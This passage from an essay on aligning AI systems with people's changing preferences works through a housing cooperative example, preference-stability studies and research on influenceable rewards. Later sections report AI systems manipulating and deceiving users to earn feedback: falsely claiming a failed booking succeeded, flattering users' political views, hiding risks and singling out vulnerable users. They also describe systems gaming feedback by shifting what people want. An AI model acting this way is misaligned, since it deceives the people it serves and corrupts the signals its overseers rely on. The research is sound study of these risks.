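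Multiplying all four numbers gives each self its own claim, much as Pettigrew pictures a person as a group. But his weighted average lets one self's gain offset another's loss, whereas the product is zero if either self ends up with nothing, however much the other gains. With equal weights, his rule favours plan X, as the plain sum does.

### Turns or compromise

Plan X amounts to taking turns, and plan Y amounts to a compromise. Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer discuss a similar choice, repeated every round, in *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*. One option gives the first person 3 and the second nothing, another does the reverse, and a third gives each of them 1. The third option, the compromise, has the highest product of the two people's payoffs in any single round. But if they take turns, each gets an average of 1.5 per round, compared with 1 if they always compromise.

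Freeman and colleagues therefore want to maximise the product of people's long-run totals. Since nobody knows what later rounds will offer, they study two rules that use only the present round and the totals so far. The first picks the option that leaves the highest product of totals. In the example, it picks the compromise in the first round. All three options tie in the second round, and from the third round at the latest the rule alternates between the two people. The second rule divides each person's rating of an option by their total so far and picks the option with the highest sum.

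These rules can select different options. Suppose two people's totals so far are 1 and 3. Option A would add 2 and 3 to these totals, and option B would add 3 and 1. The rule based on products selects A, by 18 (3 × 6) to 16 (4 × 4). The rule that divides by past totals selects B, by 3⅓ (3/1 + 1/3) to 3 (2/1 + 3/3), because it gives more weight to the person who has had less.

Multiplying households' long-run totals also means that they needn't agree on a unit for their ratings, because the best long-run plan stays the same if one household doubles all of its ratings. But each household's ratings at different times still have to be on the same scale. If a household starts using higher numbers in 2026 for the same strength of feeling, its long-run total gives too much weight to the later years.

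Both rules give high priority to anyone whose total is zero. This is reasonable when everyone joins at the same time, but in a cooperative it would put a household that moved in last week ahead of one that has got its way only once in ten years. Starting newcomers at the average total would avoid this.

Taking turns is fair only if people are still there, and still want the same thing, when their turn comes. Suppose that under plan X, the person who waits has a probability q of moving out or changing their mind by the second period, in which case they get nothing from either plan in that period. Waiting for a 4 is then worth 4(1 − q) to them, and the compromise is worth 1 + (1 − q), so waiting is better if q is below two thirds. With five-year turns in a building where a fifth of households leave every five years, waiting is clearly better. If 60% leave, it is barely better, even before counting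 those who stay but change their minds. A family that wants a playground for its four-year-old gains little from a promise to build one in five years. Whoever goes first avoids this risk, so the cooperative should at least draw lots for the order.

Taking turns works best for decisions that come up often and are easy to reverse, such as what to show at film night. The courtyard can't become a car park every other year, but households can share the space through mixed use.

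## Telling a change of values from noise and error

Every rule so far weights a preference by when members hold it. Some people would say instead that a preference should count if the person understood the options and reached it by learning or reflection, and that its date doesn't matter in itself. Suppose the 2021 households wanted parking because of a false rumour that the council was about to ban parking on the street. On this view, the cooperative could discount their ratings because of the rumour, regardless of when they gave them. It could also discount recent ratings from 2026 households that like the playground only because they have misread the plans.

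If this view is right, the three sets of courtyard ratings might reflect the same preferences with different mistakes. If those mistakes were corrected, nobody would have to choose which date's ratings to use.

### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a request based on a factual error. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. What Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was is an informed preference, which Yudkowsky calls his volition.

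Yudkowsky extended the idea to all of humankind to find a goal for a future superintelligent system. In his proposal, the system should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might offset a weak and confused one held by 60%, so agreement isn't decided by majority vote.

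He uses three ad hoc quantities to describe how far an extrapolation can be trusted. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Bykvist's person who would regret either marrying or staying single is also muddled. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B as soon as he saw inside it, so the distance is short.

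As these quantities grow, the system should become more reluctant to act, and much more reluctant to bring something about than to prevent it. A prediction that residents would bitterly regret a car park might be enough to rule one out, but a prediction that they would come to love a moss garden that none of them sees the point of today would not be enough to plant one. Yudkowsky wrote in the same essay that it was already out of date, and he no longer assumed that these rules belonged in the system from the start.

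He also warns people against extrapolating a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because we predict badly and like to meddle. He thought different precautions would apply to a superintelligence, but a system that manages a courtyard is in a position much closer to that of a person guessing a friend's wishes. It can tell households that the rumour is false and ask them again, but it shouldn't decide that they would want a garden if they were wiser.

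Extrapolation still requires choosing a date, because it has to start from particular people. Yudkowsky starts from those alive when the system is built. The residents of 2021 and those of 2026 might end up wanting the same thing if they learned enough, but nothing guarantees it. Yudkowsky accepts that the result may change as humanity makes further decisions, and says the system should leave options open where it can't predict those decisions. The cooperative can leave options open with movable benches, but not with building work that lasts ten years.

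Yudkowsky also considers letting the programmers check the predicted outcome before the system acts, and asks, "should the past have a veto over the future?" Americans of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 would have been horrified by much of it. Even most abolitionists, he thinks, would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If present people can block whatever shocks them, they will block moral progress along with the system's mistakes, but without a veto nobody will catch those mistakes. Yudkowsky left this open. The choice between current and anticipated preferences thus remains, even though everyone's wishes were supposed to be fully informed by this point.

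### Well-informed people who still change

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call informed preferences a partial solution. Informed preferences work when people are discovering what they like, or when their beliefs about the world change. They might also work when people change their preferences through reflection, if a system could predict what people would want after thinking harder.

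But people's preferences can also drift, or change through experience or deliberate effort, such as practising an art form in order to appreciate it. Tan and colleagues argue that after such changes, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. A couple might want a playground in their courtyard at 35 and quiet at 60 while knowing the same facts about courtyards. Correcting their mistakes would leave both preferences unchanged, so the system would still have to choose between them.

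People also adapt to what they can get. Residents who asked for a garden for years and never got one may now give it a 4 because they have stopped hoping. They aren't missing any fact about gardens, yet most of us would hesitate to take the 4 at face value. The problem seems to be how they arrived at it. So the test has to cover the process as well as the information, and somebody must decide which processes are legitimate. Tan and colleagues find no obvious way to decide this, which is especially hard when the system itself helped cause the change.

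They aren't satisfied with averaging across a person's past, present and future selves either. Averaging leaves open how much weight each self should get, which was Burri's complaint about Pettigrew's theory, and they think it also overlooks the practical unity that makes someone a person rather than a collection of moments.

### Agreed norms as the target

Tan and colleagues propose that designers stop treating preferences as the target. A system should instead follow standards that suit its role, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards. The paper points out that some training already works this way. People who rate a language model's answers are usually judging whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, even if they wouldn't want it for themselves, so their ratings are evidence about a standard.

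The standards for the system that manages the courtyard might be to keep step-free access, to consult everyone affected before starting work that is too expensive to undo, and to give no extra weight to households that complain a lot. Neighbours who disagree about the playground could agree on all of these. Tan and colleagues expect people to agree on principles far more easily than on a ranking of every outcome. Standards can also protect people whose preferences would be outweighed in an average. For example, most users might enjoy a language model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but a standard could let the copyright holders refuse.

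Norms change too. Tan and colleagues want systems that adapt to norms "as they evolve", so a designer has to decide which year's norms apply and whether they bind households that arrived after the agreement. Madison raised the same problem about laws. Where people haven't agreed on norms, Tan and colleagues suggest using norms those people would agree to. This has the advantage of including the residents of 2034 as imagined negotiators, but somebody must then forecast their preferences to guess what they would insist on.

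Norms may also leave the decision open. All four courtyard uses could meet the three standards above, and the cooperative would need its members' preferences to choose among them.

Written norms make change easier to recognise. If members vote in May to amend the house rules, everyone can find out what changed, when, and by what procedure. A household's rating of parking, by contrast, may differ in the next survey with no such record. Changes in unwritten norms are also harder to track. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, people rely on an AI assistant more when its picture of their values matches the values they hold, whether or not those values still suit their circumstances. This can lead to what the paper calls "trust traps", in which a person and an assistant keep agreeing while neither adapts to changed circumstances. An unwritten rule against ball games could survive this way.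 Residents would trust the system because it enforces the rule they are used to, even if the frail tenants whom the rule protected had left years ago.

A designer who adopts norms therefore still has to look at changed answers and work out what kind of change they show.

### Sixty choices at a time

The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, cited earlier for its figures on how quickly answers go out of date, is the most detailed attempt to use data to tell a change of values from noise and error. They want AI systems to follow legitimate changes, such as a judgement that matures with reflection, and to ignore arbitrary ones, such as lapses of attention.

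In each session, participants made 60 choices between two patients in need of a kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life they would gain, their years on the waiting list, their dependents, their drinking and any violent crimes. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients between left and right to make the repeats harder to recognise. Of 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and only 132 did so in all five. People who keep coming back may be more careful than those who drop out, so the general public's answers could be less stable than the results suggest.

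The study measures stability in two ways. Response stability uses only the repeated choices:

response stability = times the person chose their usual patient ÷ times they faced the choice

Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%. Stability cannot fall below 50%, because the usual answer is by definition the one the person gives at least half the time. The earlier figure of 6% to 20% is how often people depart from their usual answer. Two answers from the same person differ more often than that, about a third of the time when stability is 80%.

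Model stability uses all 60 choices. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, had the models from two sessions decide 10,000 random cases, and counted how often they agreed. They then corrected for agreement by luck:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Model stability is 0.6 if two models agree in 80% of cases and would agree in 50% by chance. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew.

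A person can be stable on one measure and unstable on the other. Someone who always weighs the same facts the same way may still give varying answers when two patients are almost equally deserving, and someone who answers the six repeated choices consistently may change how they decide the rest.

### Four groups

Keswani and colleagues divided the participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups.

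| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied on few facts, then on fewer |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Started with more facts, then relied on fewer |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Relied on many facts throughout, with little change |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Relied on many facts, and kept changing their weights |

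Because the dividing line is the median, "stable" only means more stable than about half of the other participants. Even if everyone had been extremely consistent, about half would have been classed as unstable.

The study used entropy to measure how many facts a person relied on. Entropy is zero if one fact decides everything and highest if all eight matter equally. It fell over time in both groups with more stable answers. For the 153 people who were less stable on both measures, the study reports a strong correlation (0.74) between the session number and how far their weights had shifted. This correlation is weaker evidence of changing values than it looks, because the measure adds up the shifts from all sessions so far. It can only go up, even for someone whose weights varied at random around the same values.

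Answers were less stable when the choice was difficult, when the person relied on many facts and, to a smaller extent, when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability isn't just random noise. This doesn't quite follow, since random error would also show up mostly in difficult choices. A small slip in weighing the facts will change someone's answer if they see the two patients as almost equally deserving, but not if they see one as clearly more deserving.

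### What instability costs a model

Less stable people are harder to predict. A small neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate that was, on average, 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people less stable on both measures than for the 147 more stable on both. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an old language model, trained on half of everyone's answers pooled together. The pooled model made more errors than the individual ones in every group, so its smaller gap is not an advantage.

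Neither figure shows that anyone's values changed. If a person gives their usual answer to a question 80% of the time, no model can predict their answers with better than 80% accuracy, even if their values never change. As noted earlier, errors for the least stable people mostly grew with the number of questions since training. This is better evidence of change, because noise alone would make a model equally inaccurate from the start.

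### Tired or settled?

The people whose answers were more stable came to rely on fewer facts. They may have become tired or bored and stopped considering everything on the screen, or they may have worked out, over hundreds of choices, what they thought mattered.

Suppose a participant deciding who should get a kidney starts by weighing years of life gained, dependents and waiting time, but by the last session goes almost entirely by years gained. Patient A would gain 15 years. Patient B would gain 10, has three children and has waited much longer. A model trained on the first session would give the kidney to B, and one trained on the last would give it to A. If the participant was tired by the last session, the system should use the first, when they were still considering all three factors. If they had settled on a view, it should use the last. Averaging the two sessions would mix a considered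 judgement with a careless one without identifying which was which.

The evidence is mixed. Sessions took about 22 minutes and were about 45 hours apart on average, so people had plenty of time to recover from tiredness, though boredom with the task could have built up. Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each fact had influenced them, and those with more stable answers tended to name more facts than their choices reflected. They may still have thought those facts mattered but stopped taking the trouble to weigh them, or they may have found it awkward to tell researchers that a patient's children don't matter.

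A better test would compare the beginning and end of each session. A tired person should rely on fewer facts by the sixtieth choice and on more again two days later, whereas a person whose view has settled should still rely on fewer after the break. Researchers could also give some people ten choices per session and others sixty, over the same number of days. If only the people with sixty choices came to rely on fewer facts, fatigue would be the more likely cause.

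People who relied on many facts throughout are similarly hard to interpret. They may not have made up their minds yet, in which case the system should keep asking. Or they may think that a decision about someone's life deserves a fresh look every time. In that case, Keswani and colleagues suggest, the system could follow their current preferences and show them where their answers conflict. The right training method also depends on why people's answers vary, because giving more weight to recent answers would be a mistake unless their values have really changed.

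Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle such questions, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. Their study supports a concern in *Constructive Alignment* that preferences exist at several layers and it is unclear which should have authority. A participant's individual answers, the weights that best fit those answers and the factors they say they care about can each point to a different patient.

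The study covers only decisions about hypothetical patients, made by laypeople with nothing at stake. Participants who completed all five sessions did so in a little over eight days on average, and Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods.

### How much of the change comes from the measuring

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two smaller, earlier versions of the study, which analysed 19 and 52 people over up to ten sessions in two weeks. When one patient had a clear advantage, almost everyone gave the same answer every time. In the four repeated choices that divided participants, people departed from their usual answer 10% to 14% of the time. Accidental clicks don't explain these departures. In the larger study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and for the repeated choices they went back less than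 2% of the time.

This older work includes a check that anyone fitting models to people's preferences should copy. Boerstler and colleagues took a fixed rule, such as giving the kidney to whoever has waited longer, then to whoever has more dependents, and so on. They applied it without error to the same cases that participants had seen and fitted a separate model to each session's answers. Although the rule never changed, models from different sessions agreed only about 89% of the time in the larger study, compared with about 80% for real people. Fitting a model to 60 answers can therefore produce about 11 points of disagreement by itself, more than half of the 20 points found for real people. The exact share is uncertain, because the way people decide may be harder or easier for a model to learn than the rule.

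Models of two different people agreed about 73% of the time, only slightly less often than models of the same person from different sessions. The true gap is probably wider, because Boerstler and colleagues trained the models of different people on all of each person's sessions, but trained the same-person models on single sessions. With so much more data, the models of different people should contain less fitting error.

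People may also vary their answers because they don't mind which patient gets the kidney. Someone who is indifferent and picks each patient half the time has a stable preference but gets the lowest possible score for response stability. A survey can deal with this by offering "no preference" as an answer. Otherwise a system may record a change of mind each time an indifferent household ticks the other box.

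### Noise in a group

A group's average is less sensitive to this kind of noise than any one member's answer. Suppose each of the 100 households' ratings of a courtyard use is typically off by two points in either direction, independently of its neighbours' ratings. The average is then typically off by 0.2 points. Random error of this size couldn't have raised the playground's rating from 2 to 8, and it is unlikely to have produced the playground's one-point lead over mixed use in 2026. Errors that large would require something that pushes many households' ratings the same way, such as a sunny week.

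Noise can more easily reverse a close vote. In one of the choices that Boerstler and colleagues repeated, participants picked one patient 53% of the time, and individuals departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time. Suppose the cooperative held a simple majority vote in which 53 households usually favoured the playground and 47 usually favoured mixed use, and each had a 15% chance of voting against its usual view. Mixed use would win nearly a quarter of the time, even though no household's values had changed.

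### Asking a third time

Two surveys can show that an answer changed, but it takes a third to show whether the change lasted. In *How stable are moral judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave the same people sacrificial dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. Participants judged whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others. Between the first two rounds, they moved their rating at least slightly in 49% of cases. In 14% of cases, they stopped making a particular judgement or started making it.

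Those changes tended not to persist in the third round. People who scored higher on tests of reflection and open-minded thinking were no more or less likely to change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore found no sign that people often changed their minds for reasons, which would be the clearest kind of legitimate change.

Sociologists use the same idea to study changes over years. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) compare two explanations for why people's answers to a question change. In one, each person has a settled disposition, and passing influences push their answers above or below it. In the other, people update their views and the new views last. Suppose a household rates parking 9 and then 3. If it has updated its view, its third rating should be close to 3. If both ratings were scattered around a settled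 disposition, the third should fall between them, and the first rating predicts it as well as the second does.

The evidence mostly favours settled dispositions over updating. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in the General Social Survey, an American survey that interviewed some people three times between 2006 and 2014. The pattern was complicated but fitted settled dispositions somewhat better. Their later method, applied to more than 500 questions, gave stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

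If that held for the courtyard, parking's rating would be more likely to have fallen from 9 to 3 because households moved in and out than because residents changed their views. A designer would also have reason to average a resident's old and new answers, since both would be noisy measurements of the same disposition. Pettigrew instead supports averaging because he thinks a person's earlier and later selves both have a claim.

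But a few years may be too short to see lasting change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that the evidence for stability comes from short panels, and that it conflicts with growing evidence from longer ones that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. The study draws on six long-running panels and proposes a model in which early experience has lasting effects but change remains possible. If major transitions cause the change, an average over everyone could look stable because few people go through one in any given year. The values of residents in a building full of young families may therefore be less stable than those of the country as a whole.

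The cooperative has only two surveys, so it can't yet tell whether residents who revised their ratings have changed permanently. It could survey the same households again after a year and ask those whose answers differ from their 2021 answers whether they learned something new, their circumstances changed, or they now see the matter differently. People's explanations of their own choices aren't always accurate, as the kidney study suggests, but the cooperative can check some of them against facts such as a birth or a sold car.

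The cooperative may know why a household's answer changed and still not know how long to rely on the new one. A household that had twins in 2023 may now want a playground. This preference isn't noise or the result of a mistake, but the twins will be 13 by the time the cooperative can afford to change the courtyard again.

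## When the system changes the preferences it counts

The parents changed their minds about the courtyard because they had twins, and the system that manages it didn't influence them. But a system that makes decisions for people over many years can also change what they want, and it may score better by doing so.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by continuing the story of Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her future orders for fast food. Suppose its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it scored higher in training when it soothed her worries about her health than when it kept urging her to eat well. The assistant therefore soothes her and helps her order burgers, and Alice ends up truly satisfied. The Alice who made the request might have been horrified. A rule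 that counts later preferences counts this satisfaction in full, even though the assistant caused it.

### A model in which the standard can move

In an ordinary Markov decision process, one reward function judges every step. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each standard by which the person might come to judge things. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process and write it as

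M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world, A the set of actions and Θ the set of standards. R_θ(s, a, s′) is how someone with standard θ would rate taking action a in state s and ending up in s′. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state s′ and the next standard θ′. Every action can therefore change both what happens and how the person judges it.

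A standard includes anything that affects a person's ratings, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. A change in θ may therefore be the kind of noise or error that the kidney study tried to separate from a change of values. The model doesn't separate them, because current methods of learning what people want can't do so reliably.

A designer could instead treat θ as part of the state and keep a single reward function, but would still have to decide whose ratings go into that function. Any choice gives an ordinary Markov decision process, though its states may need to contain the whole history, so the mathematics doesn't determine whose ratings to use.

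Sometimes one policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have, so there is no need to decide which set should count. When there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob uses a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing for one step turns him back. He rates each step as follows.

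| Bob's standard | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Each version of Bob also has a view about what the system should do while he is the other version. Natural Bob never wants to see the theories, even at times when he would believe them, while the conspiracy theorist always wants to see them. No policy is best by both standards, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

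Suppose the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20, while showing him the theories scores −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30 and showing him the theories scores 100. Influencing Bob therefore gives the higher total once there are at least three steps, and each further step widens the gap by 90 points.

One objection is that Bob would have rated the influence worse than −100 if he really minded it. Natural Bob would have to rate it below −800 to prevent it over ten steps, and below −8,900 over a hundred. But if he can give more extreme ratings, so can conspiracy-theorist Bob, and neither would have a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues liken this to strategic voting between a person's selves.

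The sum also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which was already a problem for Pettigrew's averages. In another of the paper's examples, a person initially rates doing nothing at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, the person rates them at 25 and 20. Both sets of ratings favour doing nothing by five points. Yet over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains only because the person gives higher numbers after being influenced. In a building, it could raise its score in the same way by making residents rate more generously.

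### Influence compared with what?

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a policy of always doing nothing. They use "natural reward evolution" to mean the way a person's standards would develop under that policy. A policy influences the person if it makes any path of standards more or less likely than doing nothing would. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that best achieves it influences the person.

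This definition also covers side effects. Suppose the best way to heat a building makes residents spend more time indoors and lose interest in the courtyard. The heating system then has an influence incentive, even though its objective doesn't include the courtyard.

By this definition, almost any decision about the courtyard counts as influence. In the earlier example, residents would rate a playground 3 in 2031 if the cooperative did nothing, but 10 if they had lived beside one. The definition doesn't imply that influence is bad.

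It can be hard to say what counts as doing nothing. A heating system can leave the thermostat alone, but a service that recommends articles has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Derek becomes a poet

If counting the new preferences causes the problem, the obvious remedy seems to be to ignore them. A system that judges everything by people's initial preferences seems to gain nothing by changing them.

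This can fail by locking a person into his current preferences, which is called lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers collect his ratings, the best policy according to those ratings is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovered, the system would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Retraining may not help, because Bob would ask for the same thing again.

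More surprisingly, a system that serves only a person's initial preferences can also change that person and leave them unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike it. By Derek's initial standard, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate every step at −10.

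Charlie's case has the same structure. He wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than his target, so he drinks one. The system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he raises his target to three. He then drinks two, which is perfect by his initial standard but scores −5 by his new one, because he is worried and still missing his target.

### Eight objectives

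Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. In the table, r(θ, t) is the rating that someone with standard θ gives step t. The initial standard is θ₀, the standard at step t is θₜ and the final one is θ_H. Each sum runs over all the steps.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards moving people to standards that give higher ratings |
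| Final | Σ r(θ_H, t) | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial | Σ r(θ₀, t) | Later standards don't count, so why change them? | Lock-in, and cases like Derek's |
| Natural shifts | Σ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ if the system does nothing) × r(θ, t) | People develop without the system, and it should keep up | Can't help people improve on that development, and still pushes Derek |
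| Constrained real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the natural evolution unchanged | Rules out influence altogether | May leave almost nothing the system can do |
| Myopic | r(θₜ, t) for the present step only | A system that ignores the future can't plan to exploit it | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | Σ r(θ*, t) for one chosen standard θ* | Some standards are better than others | Someone has to choose θ*, and serving it can still move people away from it |
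| Unambiguously desirable | A policy at least as good as doing nothing by every θ, and not improvable for one θ without a loss for another | No version of the person is worse off than without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

Several of these formalize rules discussed earlier. Initial reward is based on past preferences, final reward on later endorsement, and natural shifts on a do-nothing forecast. Real-time reward counts only now-for-now preferences. Carroll and colleagues place Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition under privileged reward.

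The next table lists what the objectives recommend for Bob (who starts with his natural standard), for Derek, and for a service that can show news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher rating at first, but it leaves readers disillusioned and lowers later ratings. The table omits privileged reward because what it recommends depends on the chosen standard.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
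| Real-time | Influence, from three steps | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Influence | Push until the last step, then stop | News |
| Initial | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait, until readers are disillusioned |
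| Unambiguously desirable | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

Final reward produces an especially odd result for Derek. The assistant makes him live as a poet until just before the end, presumably so that the Derek who judges is ambitious rather than unhappy.

Only constrained reward and unambiguous desirability avoid harm in all three cases, and both do so by recommending the default every time. Unambiguous desirability can also allow other actions. In another example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook would prefer cooking and the teacher would prefer teaching, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying undecided is worst, so a system may push Taylor toward either career.

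The courtyard decision could also go either way. Consider only the playground and the garden, and suppose that residents would always rate the courtyard as it stands at 3, even if their other preferences changed. The garden gets 4 from today's residents, 9 from those of 2031 if nothing happens, 6 from people who have lived beside a playground and 9 from people who have lived beside a garden. All four ratings are above 3, so it passes. The same groups, in the same order, give the playground 8, 3, 10 and 2, and the 2 rules it out. But if the cooperative builds the playground, nobody will have lived beside a garden, so on Bykvist's view the 2 would be irrelevant.

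If residents rated the present courtyard at 5 instead, the garden would fail as well, because today's residents rate the garden at only 4, and the cooperative would have to leave the courtyard unchanged. These figures are also averages, and if the test applied to each household separately, one household that preferred the courtyard as it is could block every change.

### Looking further ahead, or less far

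A designer might hope to avoid this by limiting how far ahead the system plans, because influencing Bob isn't worthwhile within two steps.

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about the opposite case, that of very long horizons. It covers a simplified world without chance, in which the person has two possible standards and can't return to the first after an influence action has moved them to the second. Suppose that some policy earns a higher average rating per step after the change than any policy can earn without it:

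average after influence − best average without influence > ε

where ε is a fixed positive amount, however small. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive if the horizon is long enough. Changing the person costs a fixed amount, while the gain recurs at every step, so the total gain eventually exceeds any such cost. Bob's case falls outside the theorem, since he can change back, but the arithmetic is similar.

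Suppose the cooperative's system tries to maximise residents' weekly ratings of the building, which average 6. It could spend ten weeks sending messages praising the services it already provides. The messages annoy people, so ratings drop to 4 during the campaign, then settle at 6.1. The campaign loses 20 points in total and then gains 0.1 a week, so it takes another 200 weeks, or just under four years, to make up the loss. The system would therefore send the messages if it planned ten years ahead, but not if it planned only two.

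Short horizons also keep the system from learning some forms of influence. If a form of influence takes ten steps, training that covers only five can't reward it. But clickbait works in a single step, and its bad effects appear only later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues built an example to show how irregular the effect of horizon length can be. In it, influence increases the system's reward only when the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps.

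It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. A video service may choose one video at a time, but rank the candidates by how long it predicts the viewer will watch over the whole session. If the service keeps retraining on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the policy a long-range planner would have found.

### What training methods reward

Carroll and colleagues match common training methods to the eight objectives. Training recommender systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, resembles real-time reward, because clicks reflect what users want when they click. Training language models on human ratings resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. If each whole answer counts as one step, the same training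 looks more like myopic reward. Learning a person's preferences once and then optimising long conversations to suit those preferences would resemble initial reward.

These matches are approximate. For example, they depend on the system being able to infer a person's standard from what it observes. If it can't, the learned ratings mix different people and moods in arbitrary proportions, and the system in effect serves a privileged standard that nobody chose.

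Two more recent systems fit the description reasonably well. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on simple positive signals from users instead of paid raters' judgements. Because users judge their own conversations, this is closer to real-time reward, at least for a single step. In live tests, the method significantly increased positive feedback but also created ways to game it.

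*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) reports how Meta trained 15 generations of a chat model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, which supplied the main reward. Meta also predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but used those predictions only to help select training examples, because users' behaviour was too noisy. Each step of training therefore resembles final or myopic reward. The whole process has a longer horizon, because Meta repeatedly deployed a new model, collected fresh conversations and trained the next one, with the stated aim of increasing engagement.

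Neither work shows how companies now train their main general-purpose assistants, and Nie and colleagues themselves call the development of conversational models "largely opaque".

### Simulated users and real ones

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when its reward is a thumbs-up. They started from a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on those ratings and let it talk to the simulated users again. The conversations came from 28 kinds of scenario in four groups:

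- In therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs.
- When a booking failed, it learned to claim success or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users asked about political issues, it learned to agree with them, however extreme their views.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks, which made them much more likely to try it.

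Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The advice about smoking comes closest to Bob's case, because the model changed what users did and then received better ratings from them. But the researchers designed the simulation so that users who took the harmful step enjoyed it, and they call this design unrealistic.

The therapy result held even when only 2% of users rewarded manipulation. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and treated the others properly. In a building of 100 households, 2% is two households, and an inspector who checked ten at random would miss both about 81% of the time.

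Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but the resulting model was sometimes manipulative in subtler ways.

These users were language models, so the experiment can show what the training rewards but not how far a system would shift a real person's opinions. Meta's tests involved real people. In week-long comparisons with a baseline, seven of eight newly deployed models increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of its breadth and 19.4% on a measure of its depth. But these tests measured how people used the product, and users may have had better conversations or may have come to want more of them. To tell which, Meta would have had to ask people what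 they wanted before and after using the new model, and compare their answers with those of people who hadn't used it.

### Making members agree

A system that serves a group can also raise its score by making the members' preferences more alike. Klassen and colleagues point out that less diverse preferences might be easier to satisfy. Suppose half the households rate a playground 10 and a garden 0, and the other half do the reverse. Whichever the system chooses, the average rating is 5. If it converted either half to the other's view, the average could be 10. Multiplying people's totals, as some of the fairness rules do, doesn't remove this incentive, because everyone's total is highest when everyone wants the same thing and gets it.

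The system can also raise the average rating without changing anyone's mind. Klassen and colleagues mention that AI systems could influence a group's demographic make-up. In the earlier playground example, the average rating rises when dissatisfied households move out and happier ones replace them.

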